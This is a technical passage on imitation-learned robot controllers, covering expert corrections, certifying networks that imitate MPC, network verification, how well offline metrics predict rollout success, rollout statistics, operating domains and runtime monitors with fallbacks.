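Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, is easier for the person than the original DAgger. The network controls the robot while a person watches. When the robot starts to go wrong, the person takes over and either brings it back on course or finishes the task. Only the person's actions become new examples. The person can see how the robot responds to their actions and can prevent some damage, but has to keep watching and react in time. If they take over late, the new examples won't include the moment when a small correction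 would have been enough.

Zeng and colleagues partly automated this in their furniture study, which used three rounds of expert corrections. A person reviewed recordings of failed runs and marked where each began to go wrong. The simulator then returned to that moment, and a scripted expert completed the task. Each round added 40 corrections, and one person marked 1,500 failures over the whole study.

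The corrections mainly fixed basic errors, such as missing the hole or failing to screw in the leg. When the expert relied on memory, the robot still repeated its alignment movements endlessly, because the corrections depended on the same memory and had the same ambiguity as the original examples.

This test probably favours takeover, because a real robot cannot return to the exact moment before a mistake, and a supervisor has to spot the mistake as it happens. The team did not test takeover on a real robot.

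### Comparing the methods

| Method | Expert's time | Physical risk | Knowledge required | Errors it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | Ordinary demonstrations | No more than in ordinary operation | The camera's position, the shape of the ground and a rule for the corrected action | Changes of position and direction that an engineer can calculate |
| Noise injection | Ordinary demonstrations, made harder by the disturbances | Rises with the noise, but the expert stays in control | A safe and useful amount of noise | Small deviations around the expert's path |
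| DAgger | A label for every state in every round | High in early rounds, when a poor controller runs the machine | No model of the plant, but an expert who can label without acting | The learner's actual mistakes, including unexpected ones |
| Human takeover | Constant watching, plus the corrections | Depends on how quickly the person reacts | How to recognise a developing failure | Mistakes the person notices while recovery is still possible |

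For a real machine with a human expert, noise injection seems the best first choice if the machine can tolerate the noise. Shifted images take even less effort when engineers can calculate both the changed view and the right action, as Pomerleau could.

### Does the expert need to see the learner's mistakes?

DAgger is based on the idea that training has to include the states the learner reaches. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not require repeated interaction, and that one round of data collection is enough for near-optimal imitation if some of the runs are noisy. In both accounts, ordinary demonstrations alone are not enough.

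Zhang and colleagues tested the claim by imitating trained controllers for HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, in runs of 300 steps. DAgger and DART collected their data in five rounds, while plain noise injection collected it all at once. With sufficiently large noise, plain injection performed as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and was more reliable than either on Humanoid. The team attributes the Humanoid result to poor runs by the early DAgger controllers and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively.

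These results give good reason not to assume that more rounds are always better, but they are less reassuring about safety. Humanoid runs end when the figure falls, and the upper limit on the noise was set where the recorded runs retained 80% of the possible time steps. Noise at that level made a competent expert fall, which would be expensive on a real humanoid.

The theorem also depends on the network fitting the expert closely. A weighted sum of pixels may not manage this, and its larger errors can carry the plant well beyond the disturbed examples. Mario pressed against a wall is probably such a case, because small disturbances to a planner that always jumps early would seldom put him there. The theorem assumes smoothness too. Zhang and colleagues note that an MPC does not strictly satisfy this assumption, and De Baecke and colleagues' swing-up expert is a clear example.

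They leave open how much repeated interaction could add to noise injection. Their result is best read as showing that interaction is unnecessary under stated conditions, which an engineer usually cannot confirm without watching the learner run. If the learner fails in states the noisy runs never reached, labeling those states or taking over in them is worth the expert's effort. If it fails in states the expert has already demonstrated well, the more likely causes are missing inputs or missing memory, which further corrections from the same expert may not fix.

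The effort and risk of another round also depend on who the expert is. When an optimiser labels simulated runs, another round takes only computing time and puts no machine at risk, so there is little reason to stop after one. When the expert is a person and the runs use a real machine, it makes sense to save extra rounds for failures that noise did not prevent.

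## Proving behaviour within a bounded region

Training on examples of recovery makes failures less likely, but it does not guarantee that the controller will keep the plant within its limits. For some controllers, engineers can prove this, at least for a stated region of states. The strongest proofs are for networks that imitate MPC, because engineers can prove this for the MPC itself and then extend the proof to the network.

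### Inheriting the MPC's guarantee

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, set out a scheme that later work still builds on:

1. Choose a limit ε on how far the network's action may differ from the MPC's.
2. Design an MPC that keeps the plant stable and within its limits even if every action is wrong by up to ε.
3. Fit a network to that MPC's actions.
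4. Check whether the network's error stays below ε.
5. If it does, run the network in place of the MPC. If not, add examples or enlarge the network, and return to step 3.

The network's action equals the MPC's action plus an error no larger than ε. The proof from step 2 covers every sequence of such errors, whatever causes them, so nobody has to interpret the network's weights.

In the earlier plant, xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, the expert's action is −0.7x. If each action has an error e of at most ε in size, the next state is 0.5x + e, so x settles within 2ε of zero. The badly fitted controller from that example, with a gain of 0.1, fails the condition because its error of 0.6x exceeds any fixed limit as x grows.

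An MPC that tolerates errors has to plan with a margin. Suppose a difference in state grows by at most a factor L per step, and an action error of one unit moves the next state by at most Lᵤ. After n steps, the plant can be this far from the plan:

rₙ = Lᵤ ε (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

The MPC therefore keeps the state it plans for step n at least rₙ inside the real limits. With L = 1.2, Lᵤ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the margin is 0.07 after five steps, 0.26 after ten and 1.87 after twenty. If x had to stay between −1 and 1, a twenty-step plan would have no permitted final state.

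Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) report the same effect in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* for a simulated drone that moves only up and down. They allowed an error of 3 newtons in a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons, and planned 30 steps ahead. By the end of the plan, the margins had removed 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. Allowing a larger error ε makes the network easier to train but shrinks the region where the guarantee holds.

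### Checking the error by sampling

Step 4 is the hard part because nobody can compare the two controllers in every state, so Hertneck and colleagues check a random sample. For each trial, a program draws a starting state, lets the network control the simulated plant, and solves the MPC problem at every step for comparison. The trial passes only if the error stays within ε throughout the run. The program must count each run as one sample, because successive states in a run depend on each other.

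Let p be the true share of starting states that pass, and p̂ the share that passed in N independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the sample flatters the network by t or more:

P(p̂ − p ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2Nt²)

Setting both t and the right-hand side to 0.01 gives

N = ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,026

After about 23,000 trials, an engineer can say with 99% confidence that the true pass rate is no more than one percentage point below the observed rate. A safety claim needs only this lower bound. Bounding the error to one point in both directions would take about 26,500 trials. If each trial has 50 steps and the MPC solution at each step takes 20 milliseconds, 23,000 trials take a little over six hours.

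The result applies to new starts drawn from the same distribution, on a plant that behaves like the simulated one. If 99.5% of trials pass, at least 98.5% of such starts should lead to a safe run. But the starts that fail may all lie in one corner of the region, and a machine that regularly starts there could fail far more often than 1.5% of the time. Repeating the check also weakens the guarantee, because an engineer who retrains and tests ten networks, each at 99% confidence, has up to a 10% chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong.

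Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, use the empirical Bernstein inequality instead, which takes account of how much the results vary. With confidence 1 − η,

p̂ − p ≤ √(2σ̂² ln(2/η) / N) + 7 ln(2/η) / (3(N − 1))

where σ̂² is the variance of the results, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. In their test, 90.95% of 100,000 trials passed. At 99.999% confidence, the Bernstein bound puts the true rate at 90.47% or more, and Hoeffding's puts it at 90.17% or more. The gain is small because almost one trial in ten failed, which keeps the variance high. The difference is largest when nothing fails. If all 23,026 trials in the earlier calculation passed, Hoeffding's inequality would still give only 99%, while the exact binomial calculation would give 99.98%.

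Yu and colleagues also ran their network from 500,000 random starts, and every run reached the target without breaking a limit. The same binomial calculation puts the share of successful starts above 99.997% at 99.999% confidence, a far stronger result than 90.47%. Their error limit was 0.00026 for an action between −2 and 2, evidently much stricter than this plant needed, so counting successful runs was the better check here. A linear law derived from the equations also helped, because it takes over from the network near the target and has its own proof of convergence.

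### Bounding the error in every state

Sampling always leaves some share of the starts uncovered. The bound based on distance to the nearest example can remove that gap. Turned round, it says how densely the examples must lie. If the network's largest error on its examples is ε_D, every state must have an example within

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

where L_MPC and L_NN are the steepest slopes of the two control laws.

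In 2025, Alsmeier and colleagues proposed choosing the examples and training the network in this way to keep the error within the limit, so that no later check would be needed. Their pendulum demonstration was far from meeting the condition. The better network's steepest slope was about 208, and its largest error on the examples was 1.8 newton-metres. Any arrangement of 350 points over the permitted states leaves some state at least 0.15 from the nearest point. The bound therefore allows errors above 30 newton-metres, three times the torque that holds the pendulum horizontal. During the swing-up, the network broke a limit in about 40% of the time steps. The team left guarantees on the limits to future work.

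The 2026 paper by Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen applies the whole procedure to a simulated chemical reactor. Four concentrations describe the state, and the controller sets the concentration of one ingredient in the feed. The team allowed an error of 0.05 in the action, a tenth of its range. Rescaling the weights during training kept the network's slope from exceeding 3.5. With an MPC slope of 3.15 and a permitted error of 0.01 on the examples, δ was 0.006, which required 6.4 million examples. Solving them would take about 37 hours at the MPC's average speed on the team's laptop.

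Over 16,000 steps from new starting states, the network's largest error was 0.0009, far below the limit. The certificate still depends on two assumptions that Alsmeier and colleagues did not prove. The first is that the MPC's slope never exceeds their estimate, which they made from 10,000 points. If the slope were steeper between those points, the examples would be too sparse. The second is that the nearest example to any state lies on the same smooth piece of the MPC's law, which can bend sharply or jump where a constraint takes effect. They acknowledge that close spacing does not ensure this.

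A small action error is more than stability needs. From one state, swinging a pendulum left may be as good as swinging it right, and a network that picks the other direction has a large error but a good plan. Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, therefore compare costs. Let V be the cost of the best plan from the current state. If the network's plan costs more than V by at most β plus a small multiple of the squared distance from the target, then

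V(next state) ≤ ρ V(current state) + β

for some ρ below 1. The cost then settles at β / (1 − ρ) or less. With ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, it ends no higher than 1.

This argument requires the network's plan to respect every limit. In a simulation of two connected water tanks, only 38.56% of the raw plans did. A correction step, which solves a short series of easier optimisation problems, raised that to 99.92%. Wang and colleagues measured both figures on the states they had used for training, so the percentages could be lower for new states.

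To bound the extra cost, Wang and colleagues' program divides the region into pieces and fits an upper limit on the network's cost to 165 random samples in each piece. With 99% confidence, the bound on extra cost holds for at least 95% of the states in a piece. The stability theorem requires the bound to hold for every state, since a run may pass through the states where it fails. Wang and colleagues say that the sampled bound does not establish stability by itself.

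| Study | Simulated plant | Main assumptions | Examples | Time per action: MPC, then network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alsmeier and colleagues, 2025 | Pendulum, 2 measurements | Known slopes and an MPC that tolerates the error | 350 | Not given | A theorem, but no guarantee for the network tested |
| Alsmeier and colleagues, 2026 | Reactor, 4 measurements | Estimated MPC slope, and a nearby example on the same smooth piece | 6,417,883 | 20.73 ms, 0.59 ms | A bound in every state if the assumptions hold |
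| Yu and colleagues | Unstable benchmark, 2 measurements | Exact plant model, perfect measurements, random starts | 6,000,000 | 2.06 ms, 0.03 ms | At least 90.47% of starts, with 99.999% confidence |
| Wang and colleagues | Water tanks, 2 measurements | Plans that respect every limit after correction | 6,372 | 140.26 ms, 1.33 ms with correction | A cost bound for most states, without a proof of stability |

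All four plants are small and simulated, and two of the studies needed millions of examples. Yu and colleagues' network has more than a million weights for a plant with two measurements. Their MPC took 2 milliseconds on average, and a new action was due every 100 milliseconds, so there was little need to replace it with a network on the same computer.

### Bounding what the network can output

An engineer can also analyse the trained network on its own, whether its examples came from an optimiser or a person. This method, called neural network verification, takes a range for each input measurement and calculates limits on the actions the network could output for any combination of measurements within those ranges.

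A very small network shows how. Most neurons in current networks compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero, or do something similar. For the plant xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, let

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), u = −0.7h₁ + 0.7h₂

This network reproduces the expert's −0.7x exactly, but the verification program works only with ranges. If x lies between −1 and 1, each h lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Since 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, the next x lies between −1.9 and 1.9. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5. The calculated range is wider because the calculation does not account for u always being negative when x is positive.

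Splitting the range into smaller boxes recovers most of the lost precision. For x between 0.5 and 1, h₂ is zero and u lies between −0.7 and −0.35, so the next x lies between −0.1 and 0.85. For x between 0 and 0.5, the next x lies between −0.35 and 0.6. The bounds for the two negative boxes are the same with the signs reversed. These four calculations show that every state between −1 and 1 leads to a state between −0.85 and 0.85, so a run that starts between −1 and 1 stays there, however long it lasts.

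Often the new range does not fit inside the old one. The engineer then follows the set of possible states forward for a fixed number of steps, which is known as reachability analysis. Each step adds overestimation, so the computed set can grow until the result is useless. Splitting the region into smaller boxes reduces the overestimation, but dividing each of a quadrotor's 12 measurements into four ranges already produces about 17 million boxes. Better programs track how neurons vary together instead of giving each a separate range, so they need fewer boxes.

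The standard historical case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers used optimisation to compute a table of advice that took up more than two gigabytes. Researchers then fitted 45 small networks to the table, and together the networks needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, that aircraft's direction and heading, and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

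In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked rules that the networks ought to obey. One rule covered cases where another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. They proved that none of the 42 networks to which the rule applied would advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in that region. For another rule, their program found an input that made a network break it, which a rollout would have exposed only by chance.

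Some of these checks took more than a day. Each neuron is either active or outputs zero, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. A well-designed program rules out most of them early, but Katz and colleagues proved that the problem belongs to a class (NP-complete) for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Proving that a network's advice follows a rule does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) also modelled the aircraft's motion in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They bounded the advice over small boxes of inputs, then worked out every way an encounter could develop if both aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits. Networks modelled on the ACAS systems passed, but some encounters became potentially unsafe when the researchers let the aircraft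 move more freely.

Verification programs have since handled image classifiers with millions of weights, but typically only for slight changes to one image at a time. Closed-loop proofs still involve much smaller networks, with only a few hundred neurons even in benchmarks such as a quadrotor and an aeroplane with 12 measurements each. These proofs cover a small box of starting states and a few seconds of motion.

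Fabiani and Goulart (2023) computed the exact values of a network's largest error and the steepest slope of that error for the narrower case of explicit MPC, in which engineers work out the control law in advance as a set of flat pieces. Wang and colleagues point out that extending such results to nonlinear plants has proved difficult, because the MPC's optimisation problem can then have several separate solutions.

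### The model comes back

The four-box proof used the number 1.2, which describes the plant and is not part of the network. If the real number is 1.8, x grows by 10% a step under the same network. The proof is still valid for the plant it assumed, but that plant is not the real one. Julian and Kochenderfer's limits on aircraft motion are also assumptions about the plant, as are the equations inside every MPC.

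Engineers who imitate an MPC already have a model of the plant, but those who recorded a human operator because they could not model a hydraulic valve or a dirt road need to build one if they want a proof. They have to verify the network directly against that model because they cannot use the inheritance scheme. Its statistical check compares the network with the expert about 1.15 million times, over 23,000 runs of 50 steps, and no person can supply that many actions.

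This model can be rougher than one for designing a controller. The four-box proof still holds if the number lies anywhere between 1 and 1.35, even if it changes from step to step, so an engineer needs only a range that is sure to contain the true value. Such a range is often easier to measure than the exact value. But the wider the range, the less the engineer can prove, and if it is too narrow to contain the true value, the proof doesn't apply to the real machine.

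Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, start from a more cautious assumption. They learn the plant model from the expert's recordings and take it to be accurate only on those recorded trajectories. Beneath the imitating network they put an adaptive controller, which corrects for differences between the real plant and the model. Their aim is a limit, known in advance, on the "total imitation gap". This is the average distance between the real plant's state and the expert's path in the model, taken at the moment in the run when it is largest. They split it in two:

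total gap ≤ gap from imperfect imitation + gap from model errors and disturbances

For the first part, they assume that under the expert's control, any two runs of the model approach each other at a known rate λ. Let G be an upper limit on how strongly an action affects the state, and suppose the network's action error stays below e along its own run. With the best choice of the free constant in their bound, the gap between the network's run and the expert's is at most eG/λ. With G = 1, λ = 0.5 and e = 0.1, that is 0.2. To keep e small in unfamiliar states, they train the network to match how the expert's actions change with the state, as well as the actions themselves.

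The adaptive controller addresses the second part. It also allows the starting states in use to follow a different distribution from those in the recordings, which the Hoeffding check does not. This is an advance for machines whose conditions change.

The method of Gahlawat and colleagues does not need an accurate model everywhere, but its guarantee requires known limits, in every state, on the forces missing from the model and on the random disturbances. Recordings cannot supply limits for states nobody recorded, so an engineer has to get them from physics or from further experiments. The guarantee also requires exact knowledge of how actions enter the plant.

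### Why camera images resist proof

Every controller proved safe so far receives a handful of numbers. With a camera, it receives an image that depends on the plant's state x and on everything else in view, such as the light, the background and dirt on the lens. Call all of that z, and let c(x, z) be the resulting image. The closed loop is then

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(c(xₜ, zₜ)))

Following a box of states forward requires limits on the camera c as well as on the plant f. That means describing every image the camera could produce from any state in the box. This may be feasible for a pole in front of a plain wall, but nobody has such a description of a street.

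A box of pixel values is a poor substitute. Shifting the white pole in the earlier picture by one pixel changes 100 pixels. The smallest box that contains both pictures lets all 100 vary independently, so it includes 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white patterns. Almost none of these look like a pole, and most have no defined right action. The box also excludes the pole shifted by two pixels, which the controller will certainly encounter. Covering the space of images with closely spaced examples is also infeasible, because a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions.

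Sampling works better for camera images, because N in Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on the number of inputs. About 23,000 trials are enough whether the controller receives a camera image or two measurements. If the images come from a simulator, though, the result covers only scenes like those it generates. On a real machine, 23,000 one-minute runs would take 16 days without a break, and each run would need an independently chosen scene and an expert that knows the true state.

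Engineers can narrow the problem by splitting the controller in two. A network estimates the plant's position from the image, and a second controller, simple enough to verify, acts on the estimate. The proof for the second controller treats the estimate's error as a disturbance with a fixed limit, as the MPC scheme does with the network's error. Engineers still set that limit from test images, and a low sun or a wet lens can push the error beyond it.

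## Testing the controller and limiting its use

Most controllers that work from camera images have no formal guarantee, so the case for using them depends on tests. The easiest test is to compare the network's actions with an expert's on examples held out of training. This puts no machine at risk, but it often ranks controllers in the wrong order.

### What held-out error misses

Suppose a test drive yields 1,000 images, and steering commands range from −1 to 1. One network is off by 0.05 on every image, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. Another is perfect on 990 images and off by 0.5 on the ten that show a sharp turn. Both have an average squared error of 0.0025, but only the second is likely to steer the car off the road.

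In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found a similar pair among 45 networks that steered a car in the CARLA driving simulator. The two had similar errors on held-out data, but one completed most of its trials while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

The team also measured the absolute correlation between held-out error and success across the better half of the networks, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. With images from a forward camera during ordinary expert driving, the correlation was 0.39. Adding noise to the expert's steering raised it to 0.54, and adding two side cameras raised it to 0.77. The side cameras point 30 degrees off course, so their images test whether the network would steer back. A held-out set therefore needs examples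 of recovery as much as a training set does.

A different measure of error also helped. With the forward camera alone, counting the images in which the steering was off by more than a tenth of the expert's angle gave a correlation of 0.64. This count identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, whereas squared error did so in six.

These improvements shrank in harder traffic. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 networks on longer simulated routes and scored each by the share of the route it completed, reduced for collisions and other infractions. The count that had reached 0.64 fell to 0.56. Another of Codevilla and colleagues' measures, which records only whether the network chose left, right or straight on, fell from 0.65 to 0.22.

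Aich and colleagues did better by giving more weight to errors on inputs where the network's output is uncertain. They ran each network several times on the same input with random neurons switched off, and used the spread of the outputs as the weight. The correlation with driving scores rose to 0.69, which still accounts for less than half of the variation in those scores. It rose to 0.80 when they used several networks instead of switching off neurons. The team also tuned how the measure combines different errors, so a test on new networks would be stronger evidence.

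### A comparison on a real arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared validation error with success on a low-cost robot arm that had to pick up a green ball from among red ones and drop it into a basket. Cowling trained four types of network on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their errors on 25 more, and ran 930 rollouts. Within each type, networks trained on more demonstrations had lower errors and succeeded more often. But the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, and it did not predict success at all among networks trained on the same demonstrations.

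Between policy types, the ranking by held-out error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success rate. A diffusion policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of the reason is that Cowling averaged the diffusion policy's error over the next 24 actions and another type's over the next 100, and later actions are harder to predict. That can't explain the results for two other types, SmolVLA and π0.5, because both errors covered 50 actions. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were 4.98 and 5.11, yet SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

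Most of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position, which happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts, 96% of the diffusion policy's and none of π0.5's. No held-out demonstration contains this failure, because the operator always moved the arm. But the demonstrations began with a short idle period, when keeping still was correct, so a network that never moves the arm scores well on those images. When Cowling cut the idle period from the training data, the diffusion policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70. Among rollouts in which the arm did move, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often, and SmolVLA's held-out error predicted success well.

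The training error of a diffusion policy is even less suitable as a test, because it measures how well the network removes noise, not how good the final action is. On the held-out demonstrations, this error rose three- to fivefold during training, while the error in the actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. An engineer who stopped training when the noise-removal error started to rise would have stopped after a tenth of the planned steps. The error in the actions is a reasonable guide to when to stop, and an unusually high value can reveal a faulty training run, but neither error can replace a rollout.

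A trained network should be tested in new rollouts even after a change meant only to make it faster. Gao and colleagues describe a robot network that saved time by reusing parts of its analysis of earlier images. Its success rate on one set of simulated tasks fell from 100% to 68%, or to 31% when it left those parts out altogether. Checks on the error of individual actions detected neither drop. Each shortcut affected which parts of the image the network analysed next, so the omissions accumulated. Running the full analysis in the background restored the success rate to 98%.

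Changing a controller can also affect its timing. Gao and colleagues report that storing one robot network's weights with eight bits each lowered its success rate from 71.3% to 58.1%, while using four bits left it at 71.9%. The network's developers attribute the drop to the eight-bit version's slower computation, which changes when each action reaches the robot. This explanation is plausible, but with 80 rollouts per version, the difference could also be due to chance. The safest course is to test the exact version that will be used, on the computer that will run it.

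### How many rollouts are enough

If a controller succeeds in 8 of 10 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 44% to 97%. The lower limit is the rate at which 8 or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 8 or fewer would. With 80 successes in 100 rollouts, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

Ten rollouts are also too few for most comparisons. If one controller succeeds in 8 of 10 rollouts and another in 5, two equally good controllers would show a gap at least that large about 35% of the time.

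A perfect record needs the same care. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26% after 10 trials without a failure and about 3% after 100. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or three weeks of continuous one-minute runs. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 trials.

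All of this assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions of use. Ten trials on each of 60 tasks, the design behind Liber-0's 36.0% success rate, don't count as 600 independent trials for someone who wants to know about a new task. Imagine that each task either always works or always fails. The second to tenth trials on a task then only repeat the first, so the 600 trials contain 60 pieces of information. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials on the same task, the equivalent number of independent trials is

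600 / (1 + 9ρ)

This gives 600 when ρ is 0, about 130 when it is 0.4, and 60 when it is 1. The margin of error around 36% grows from 4 percentage points to 8 and then to 12. For a fixed number of trials, an engineer who wants to know how the controller will perform on new tasks should test more tasks with fewer trials on each. If the controller will do only one task, the engineer should run all the trials on that task.

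The same reasoning applies to places, objects, machines and training runs. Cowling's 930 rollouts all used one arm and the same ten ball positions, so they provide much evidence about that arm at those positions but little about performance in another laboratory. Four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations, with different random starting conditions, moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their held-out errors differed by only about 1%. A good result therefore applies only to the network tested, and an engineer who retrains has to test again.

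### Keeping the comparison fair

People running a robot test can influence the result without meaning to. They place the object by hand, decide when a slow attempt has failed, and may take more care with the controller they expect to win. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) used blind, randomised trials to avoid this. Blinding keeps the tester from knowing which controller is running. Randomising the order keeps fading light or a loosening joint from always counting against the same controller.

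The team compared diffusion policies trained on many tasks with ones trained on a single task, in simulation and on real robots. Training on many tasks first made the controllers more successful and more robust, and let them learn complex new tasks from a fraction of the data. Because the setting was controlled, the result is good evidence about which training method is better, but the success rates may not carry over to a workshop or a kitchen.

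Cowling's test included other useful precautions. Every rollout had a 30-second limit, a fixed set of ball positions and one outcome from a short list, such as "never started" or "grip failed". A later check against the camera recordings corrected 27 of 1,340 outcome labels. This 2% error rate would be too high to support a claim that a controller fails once in a thousand runs. Recording the type of failure revealed the problem with starting, which a success rate alone would have hidden.

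### Writing the operating domain

The result of a test applies only to the conditions in which it took place, so the engineer has to write them down. "Normal indoor lighting" is too vague to check. "Between 117 and 394 lux at the board" tells an operator, or a light sensor, when the controller may run. Each condition then needs comparing with both the examples and the tests, because a gap in either weakens the case for permitting it. For Cowling's ball-picking arm, with networks trained on 200 demonstrations, the comparison looks like this:

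| Condition | Examples | Tests | What the domain could permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | About 500 lux | 117–394 lux, with fewer runs in brighter light | 117–394 lux, at the success rate measured there |
| Ball position | Throughout an area about 200 mm wide, 70–290 mm from the camera | Ten fixed positions, each within 11 mm of an example | The ten positions, or the whole area after tests at random points in it |
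| Objects | One green ball and two red ones | The same | These balls only |
| Start of the task | An operator about to move the arm | The arm at rest, with no operator | Starting from rest, if the network reliably starts |
| Machine | One arm in one laboratory | The same arm | This arm only |

The first row shows a mismatch that the success rate alone would not reveal. The tests ran in dimmer light than the demonstrations, which affected some networks. The same diffusion policies started in 2 of 50 rollouts in the dim light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light.

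When conditions are likely to interact, such as dim light and a ball at the edge of the picture, their combination needs its own table row and tests.

Guidance for aviation and road vehicles sets similar standards for training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls a dataset complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operating domain, and representative if its key characteristics are distributed much as they will be in use. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, developers should specify and check the completeness and representativeness of their datasets.

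Completeness and representativeness can conflict. The delivery robot's 200 wet-floor examples may include every kind of wet floor, and so be complete in that respect, but wet floors are still far rarer in the set than in use. Conversely, a perfectly representative set contains very few examples of the rarest hazards. It makes sense to record extra examples of a rare but dangerous condition and to keep a separate, representative set for estimating how often the controller will fail.

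The description of an operating domain should also cover what happens at its edges. In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for this kind of information as part of an investigation into crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which conditions Tesla's driving system recognises and keeps driving in, which cause it to hand over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise at all. It also asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The conditions that a system cannot recognise are the most important to list, because someone else has to keep the system out of them.

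### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks for inputs that the training examples do not cover. It scores how unfamiliar each input is, using a measure such as the distance to the nearest example in the network's inner layer, and switches control to a fallback when the score passes a threshold.

In the 1990s, Pomerleau built an early check for unfamiliar roads into ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. ALVINN's middle layer had only a few neurons, and Pomerleau trained extra outputs to redraw the camera image from those neurons' values. The redrawn image resembled the real one on familiar kinds of road but matched it poorly on unfamiliar ones, a sign that the steering was probably unreliable too. The van could also run networks for different kinds of road side by side and follow the one whose redrawn image matched best.

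An engineer can set a threshold using only normal runs. Suppose the engineer records 99 of them, takes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of these values. If a new normal run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. This method, called conformal prediction, works for any score, however the network behaves.

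The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded. With one particular set, the long-run rate will usually lie between about 2% and 10%. Using one score per run also prevents false alarms from accumulating over the steps. If every step had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the steps were independent, 92% of normal 50-step runs would trigger at least one.

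The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch. A random score would also meet it, giving false alarms in 5% of normal runs, but would catch only 5% of failures. The guarantee also no longer holds when normal conditions change, for instance if the engineer recorded all 99 runs in summer and the machine is used in winter.

To estimate how many failures a monitor catches, engineers need recorded failures, preferably of several kinds. If it catches 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 68% to 99%. Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail, and the monitor catches nine of them but also raises an alarm in 5% of the normal runs, it produces about 50 false alarms and nine correct ones. A person who has to respond to all of them may soon stop taking them seriously.

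Whether an input is familiar doesn't reliably show whether it is safe. Cowling's arm got stuck at rest in a position that appears at the start of every untrimmed demonstration, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs might well have missed the problem. A timer that checks whether the arm has moved within a few seconds would have caught every such failure. De Baecke and colleagues' estimate of the time left until the pendulum reaches its target could be used similarly. Checks on inputs and checks on progress miss different failures, so it is worth using both.

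### What the fallback must be able to do

An alarm is useful only if something can bring the machine to safety from the state it has reached. Stopping may be enough for a slow robot arm in free space, but stopping the motor on the cart and pole lets the pole fall. The fallback there has to be another controller, such as the two-term law from the equations.

That controller needs to take over in time. Suppose the pole is upright when the network starts pushing the wrong way with its maximum force u_n. The fallback can push back with a maximum force u_f. For small leans, and ignoring the ends of the track, it can still save the pole if it takes over within

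t = ln(1 + u_f / u_n) / √a

where a is the constant from the equation θ″ = aθ − bu. For the one-kilogram cart and a uniform one-metre pole, √a is about 4 per second. If both controllers may use the full force of the motor, the fallback has about 0.17 seconds. A stronger motor doesn't help, because it makes the mistake stronger too. Limiting the network to half the available force extends the time to about 0.28 seconds. The monitor has to raise its alarm and the fallback has to act within that time, so a monitor that needs half a second of images is useless here, however accurate it is.

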